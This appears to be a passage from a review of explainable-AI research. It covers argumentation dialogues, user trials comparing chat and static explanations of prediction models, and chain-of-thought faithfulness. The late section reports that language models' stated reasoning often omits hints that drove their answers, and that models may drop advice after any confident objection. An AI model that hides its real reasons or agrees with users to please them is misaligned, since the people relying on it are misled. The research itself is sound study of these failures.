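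In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) study how these strengths change over a whole dialogue. They call a conclusion safe if it never falls below a chosen threshold, and live if it is at or above the threshold when the dialogue ends. It oscillates if it crosses the threshold during the dialogue. The referral in the example is live but not safe, and crosses 0.5 twice. If the doctor and nurse had stopped one step earlier, the patient would have gone home, so a clinic that uses such a system needs a rule for when to end the discussion.

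Ganguly and colleagues could guarantee stable behavior only in simple cases, such as when new arguments neither support nor attack any earlier ones. In one of their small graphs, raising the strength of a single argument first strengthened a conclusion and then weakened it. This can happen when an argument affects a conclusion through several others, some supporting the conclusion and some attacking it. Whether a fact counts for or against a conclusion, which mattered to the neurologists who rated the dementia rules, can therefore change partway through a conversation. These are mathematical results about the formulas, and they don't show how often people's own opinions switch back and forth.

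A program can at least report exactly why its conclusion changed. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) gives an example of a choice between buying and selling, scored with a simpler formula that adds supports and subtracts attacks. Selling leads by 4 to 2. Then an existing argument becomes stronger and two new ones arrive, after which buying leads by 2 to 0. The method undoes the changes to find out which ones mattered. Without the strengthened argument, the options would tie at 1 each. Removing the new argument against selling is the one change that restores the original ranking, with selling ahead by 4 to 2.

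Kampik and colleagues have so far supported their method with proofs, small examples and working code, and write that they do not yet see a way to evaluate it in real applications.

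## Whether questioning an explanation improves decisions, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who build explanations as arguments have mostly tested them with proofs and worked examples. Most trials with users have used simpler programs that answer questions about a prediction. Researchers judge these programs by whether people like them, understand the model better, or make better decisions. The results are easy to misread because a program can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. A loan officer may enjoy questioning a model and learn how it treats income, but still approve the same bad loans.

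### What practitioners asked for

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanations of machine-learning models in their work. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up the idea of a dialogue with the model themselves, and one more preferred it when the interviewers raised it. These participants wanted to ask a model why it had made a decision, as they would ask a colleague, and then ask follow-up questions.

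This is strong evidence of what these practitioners wanted, but they were mostly describing a tool they hoped to have. Dialogue also would not fix all their complaints. Twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and a static display could fix that by showing its error rate.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the kind the practitioners described. A user might ask how a model's predictions for men over twenty would change if their glucose were ten points lower. A language model translates the question into a short command, a program runs it on the prediction model, and the user gets the result in a written reply.

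Health workers and graduate students in machine learning answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five using TalkToModel, a conversational tool, and five using a point-and-click dashboard. About 82% of the health workers and 85% of the students found TalkToModel easier to use, though only 73% and 54% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Slack and colleagues report that people also answered more effectively with it. But the questions were about the model's behavior, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, and participants could consult the tool as they answered. The trial therefore measured how well people could look things up, which is useful but doesn't show that they would know when to distrust a prediction.

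*SimXAI* (2026) replaced TalkToModel's conversational part with a newer one and compared the two versions in 30 sessions. Excluding questions that users said they couldn't answer, users were right 59% of the time with the original version and 92% with the new one. Both versions were conversational, so the comparison shows how much accuracy depends on the software, but not whether conversation is better than a static display.

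### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chat

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured decisions directly. They had 306 people judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided alone, then saw an AI model's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, either on a dashboard or in one of three chats:

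- a scripted chat in which people chose questions from a menu
- a similar chat that steered people back to the facts they had named as most important
- a chat run by the language model GPT-4, which could call up the same explanations

The table includes two measures of reliance. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and it was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

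| Help beyond the advice | Correct decisions | Switched to a right answer | Kept a right answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all did worse than they would have by always accepting the AI's advice. People with any kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people without one, including when it was wrong. The GPT-4 group spent nearly twice as long on the task as the dashboard group, but kept right answers significantly less often when the AI was wrong. This rate is rough because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person's rate rests on three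 decisions at most. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the study.

According to the abstract, the chat gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but the study's own test of this hypothesis found no support for it. One measure compared the three facts that participants said had most influenced their decisions with the facts that had most influenced the model's. The GPT-4 group scored lowest, even though 89% of its final decisions agreed with the AI's. These participants usually reached the same decision as the model but gave different reasons for it. They didn't necessarily misunderstand the model, because someone who knew that it relied on credit history but thought income should matter more would also get a low score.

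The dashboard was also interactive, since users chose which explanation to open and could change an applicant's details to see what happened. The study therefore compares two ways of questioning a model and can't show how either would compare with a printed explanation.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed a more radical change, which he called evaluative AI. The person suggests an answer, and the system supplies evidence for and against it but recommends nothing, so the person would have to weigh the evidence themselves. A doctor who suspects flu, for example, would see which findings support flu and which count against it, and could then do the same for a cold.

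He and colleagues based one of their chats on this idea. If a participant had named credit history as important, the chat offered to show how credit history affected the model's predictions, or compared its importance to the participant with its importance to the model. Participants who used this chat did no better than those who used the ordinary scripted chat. But they also saw the AI's recommendation, which Miller wanted to remove, so the result is weak evidence about his main proposal.

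*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* discusses some experiments that are more encouraging for Miller. Gajos and Mamykina found that people could learn from an AI system's explanations alone, but did not get better at the task when the system also gave them a recommendation. But people tend to dislike being criticized by an AI after they have made up their minds. A more recent interface, which lets people revise a hypothesis and see how well the evidence fits it, seems to avoid this problem.

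### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

In the same paper, Buçinca, Gajos and three colleagues tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for imaginary characters with different goals, abilities and preferences.

To predict people's mistakes, the researchers fitted two linear scores, one to an exercise expert's rankings and the other to ordinary people's choices. This method is close to policy capturing. Hoffman's warning that such formulas may not show how people think matters little here, because the second score only has to predict which exercise someone will pick.

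The program then compares the two exercises on each consideration, such as cardio or the character's wish to stay indoors:

dₖ = wₖ(aₖ − pₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of consideration k in the expert's score, aₖ is how well the AI's choice meets it, and pₖ is how well the person's likely choice does. Suppose a woman wants cardio exercise, with a weight of 3, and would rather stay indoors, with a weight of 1. The AI recommends jogging, but most people would pick pilates. Jogging is ahead by 3 on cardio and behind by 1 on location. The explanation would include both jogging's advantage for her fitness goal and pilates' advantage for staying indoors. A one-sided explanation would include only the advantages of jogging.

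Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with the AI, and five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The final scores in the table are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| What participants saw | Correct afterward, without the AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
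| Comparison with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. The difference was modest, less than half a question out of five, and the researchers tested people only immediately afterward.

It is less clear that anticipating the mistake was what helped. Comparison with a predicted mistake worked better than comparison with a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .09). If addressing the reader's own error is what matters, comparison with the choice that person had just made should have worked best, and it didn't. People who were told why their own answer was worse felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted mistake, so they may have been less willing to learn from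 the explanation. But overall, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

The comparisons did not improve decisions made with the AI's help. People were right 56% to 58% of the time whether they saw a one-sided explanation or a comparison based on a predicted or actual choice, against about 31% without the AI. When the AI was wrong, people with its help were right only 14% of the time, half the rate of people working alone on the same tasks. The comparison with a predicted mistake could hardly have prevented this, because whenever the AI chose a wrong exercise, the researchers paired it with an even worse one.

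Nobody could question any of these explanations. The people who learned most had read a fixed text that addressed a mistake many people make.

### What readers add to an explanation

People can also read an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants generally understood what the explanations displayed. When they needed information that was missing, they often worked out an answer from assumptions without noticing. For example, some inferred which facts were most important from features of curves that showed how the score would change with each fact.

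An ordinary chatbot that gave them the right explanation for each question did not reliably correct these mistakes. It answered the new question, but they still misread the original explanation.

Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a chat that first tells users why the explanation they see cannot answer their question, and then shows them one that can. In an online test, each of 316 people saw one kind of explanation. Some had only the static explanation, some had a chat that pointed out its limits, and others had the full chat. The chat users asked at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. The correct answer to six of the ten was that one cannot tell from the explanation.

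The table gives the results for people who saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the score.

| | Correct when the chart had the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Static chart | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chat that pointed out the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chat that also gave another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

For the curves, accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 16% to 34% with the chat about limits, and to 61% with the full version. Accuracy also rose on the questions that could be answered from the explanation, where it would have fallen if people had simply learned to pick "cannot tell" more often.

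This is the best evidence here that a conversation can improve understanding. But the people with the static chart were not warned about its limits, and they spent about ten minutes on the study, compared with 16 for the chat users. A printed note saying "this chart does not show what would happen if a fact changed" might have produced some of the same benefit. The trial also tested only understanding and did not ask anyone to make a decision with the model.

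Satisfaction was again a poor measure of understanding. People whose chat only pointed out the chart's limits understood the chart better than people with the static version, but rated it as less detailed.

### A conversational assistant and written guidance

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, made a closer comparison by giving both groups help with the explanations. They asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals using an additive model, the same general type that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. Everyone could see the model's curves. Half could also question a language-model assistant that had access to the prediction model, while the other half got a written set of questions and answers on the topics the assistant was meant to cover.

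The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it made mistakes people could spot. For example, it sometimes predicted more rentals in strong wind. Participants practiced on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the correct answer after each one. They then made new predictions without either kind of help, with a bonus for accuracy, and answered questions about the model.

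| | Assistant | Written guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in bikes | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. People in both groups did better than the model, but this may be due more to the feedback, or to common knowledge about cycling in the wind, than to the explanations. The study had no comparison group without explanations.

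Kruschel and colleagues' figures are too imprecise to rule out a different result in a much larger sample. They don't expect one, because the differences were so small, but the reported test implies a 95% margin of about 13 bikes on either side of the 2.9-bike difference. The assistant could have reduced people's error by 10 bikes, nearly half of participants' improvement over the model, or increased it by 16. The researchers call the results preliminary and saw only modest use of either kind of help.

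### How far the case against static explanations holds

Practitioners rightly complain that static explanations leave their questions unanswered. In the trial by Xuan and colleagues, 77.5% of the questions people typed went beyond the explanation on the screen. No single chart could have answered all of these questions, and a designer would struggle to predict which ones a particular reader will ask.

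The further claim that people decide better when they can ask questions has little support. Kruschel and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy over written guidance, and He and colleagues found none from any of the chats. The clearest faults in static explanations are that they leave out their own limits and the answer the reader would otherwise have chosen, both of which a designer can add to a printed page.

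These trials also allowed only a narrow kind of questioning. Participants could ask what the model did and sometimes try out different facts, but they could not change one of its rules or add a fact it lacked, such as the patient's fall from a ladder in the clinic example. Such corrections are often the most informative objections, so the results don't rule out a benefit from allowing them.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

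A language model can take account of a fact that nobody planned for, answer follow-up questions and change its recommendation. But it is hard to know whether the reasons it gives influenced its answer.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argued that people should not treat this text as an explanation of the answer without further checks. They estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

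One definition of faithfulness requires that the steps in a chain of thought be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that they include everything relevant that influenced the answer. The usual definition is less strict because it does not require good reasoning. To test whether an answer depends on a step, researchers can replace the step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was not a reason for it.

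Much of the evidence comes from experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study, with language models in place of the shoppers. When Turpin and colleagues showed models examples in which the correct option was always in the same place, the models often picked that option on new questions. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the pattern never appeared in their reasoning.

Other researchers put a hint suggesting an answer into the question. The models usually gave that answer and wrote a derivation leading to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In other cases, a model's text contained an error that did not affect what followed. For example, one model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change.

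These findings show that a chain of thought can leave out a decisive influence, but not that every step is irrelevant. A model may still need to write out a long calculation to get it right. The figures also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are not a good estimate for current ones. Sun's thesis also includes a framework for checking whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable.

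Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because its reply is more text of the same kind. If it changes its advice after an objection, that is not good evidence that it evaluated the objection. Suppose a model recommends referring the man with chest pain, then withdraws the advice when the doctor mentions his fall. It may have done so because a fall can cause chest pain, or because it withdraws advice after any confident objection. The doctor could test this by starting again and objecting just as firmly with an irrelevant fact, such as that the man arrived by bus. If the model withdraws its advice again, its response to the fall is not evidence of medical judgment.

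Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn about this tendency to agree with users. They argue that people must be able to identify a system's assumptions, challenge them, and understand how a challenge changes the conclusion. They add that a dispute over a fact calls for more information, while people with conflicting interests may need to negotiate, and that a fixed number of rounds of debate suits neither case. Their paper reviews open problems and does not test whether deliberating with a language model improves people's decisions.

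### An assistant that queries a fixed model

The assistants in the bike and credit-card studies worked differently. The language model interpreted the question and chose an operation, but a separate program calculated the answer from the prediction model. At the clinic, a doctor might ask such an assistant whether a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace would have been referred without it. The program would subtract 4 points from her score of 6, leaving 2, which is below the threshold, so the answer would be no. Anyone can check this against the score. If a language model made the recommendation itself and gave the same answer, there would be no formula to check it against, though someone could delete the trace from the record and run the model again.

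The assistant can still translate a question into the wrong command, and the user may then get a correct answer to something she didn't ask. The best version of TalkToModel's translator produced exactly the right command for 77% of test questions about diabetes, 66% of those about reoffending and 64% of those about credit. When the fixed model is a neural network, as in the credit-card study, the assistant's explanations may also be approximations.

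Correct calculations also don't stop people from relying too much on the model. The GPT-4 chat in the loan study drew on the same explanations as the dashboard, yet its users were the least likely to keep a correct answer. He and colleagues suggest that fluent conversation made people overestimate how well they understood the AI.

The fixed model contains no answer to some questions, such as why an abnormal trace is worth 4 points. A language model will readily supply a medical reason. The reason may be good, but the clinic's score doesn't contain it, so it is a reconstruction of the kind Wick and Thompson proposed. The exercise study relied on such additions. The judgment that jogging was better for cardio came from the expert's score, and GPT-4 added that cardio helps people lose weight. One of the researchers read every explanation before participants saw it, and the only notable errors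 were a few that confused characters who liked exercising indoors with those who preferred to be outside. A hospital could not check a live conversation this way, but its software could at least mark which sentences came from the score and which the language model had added.
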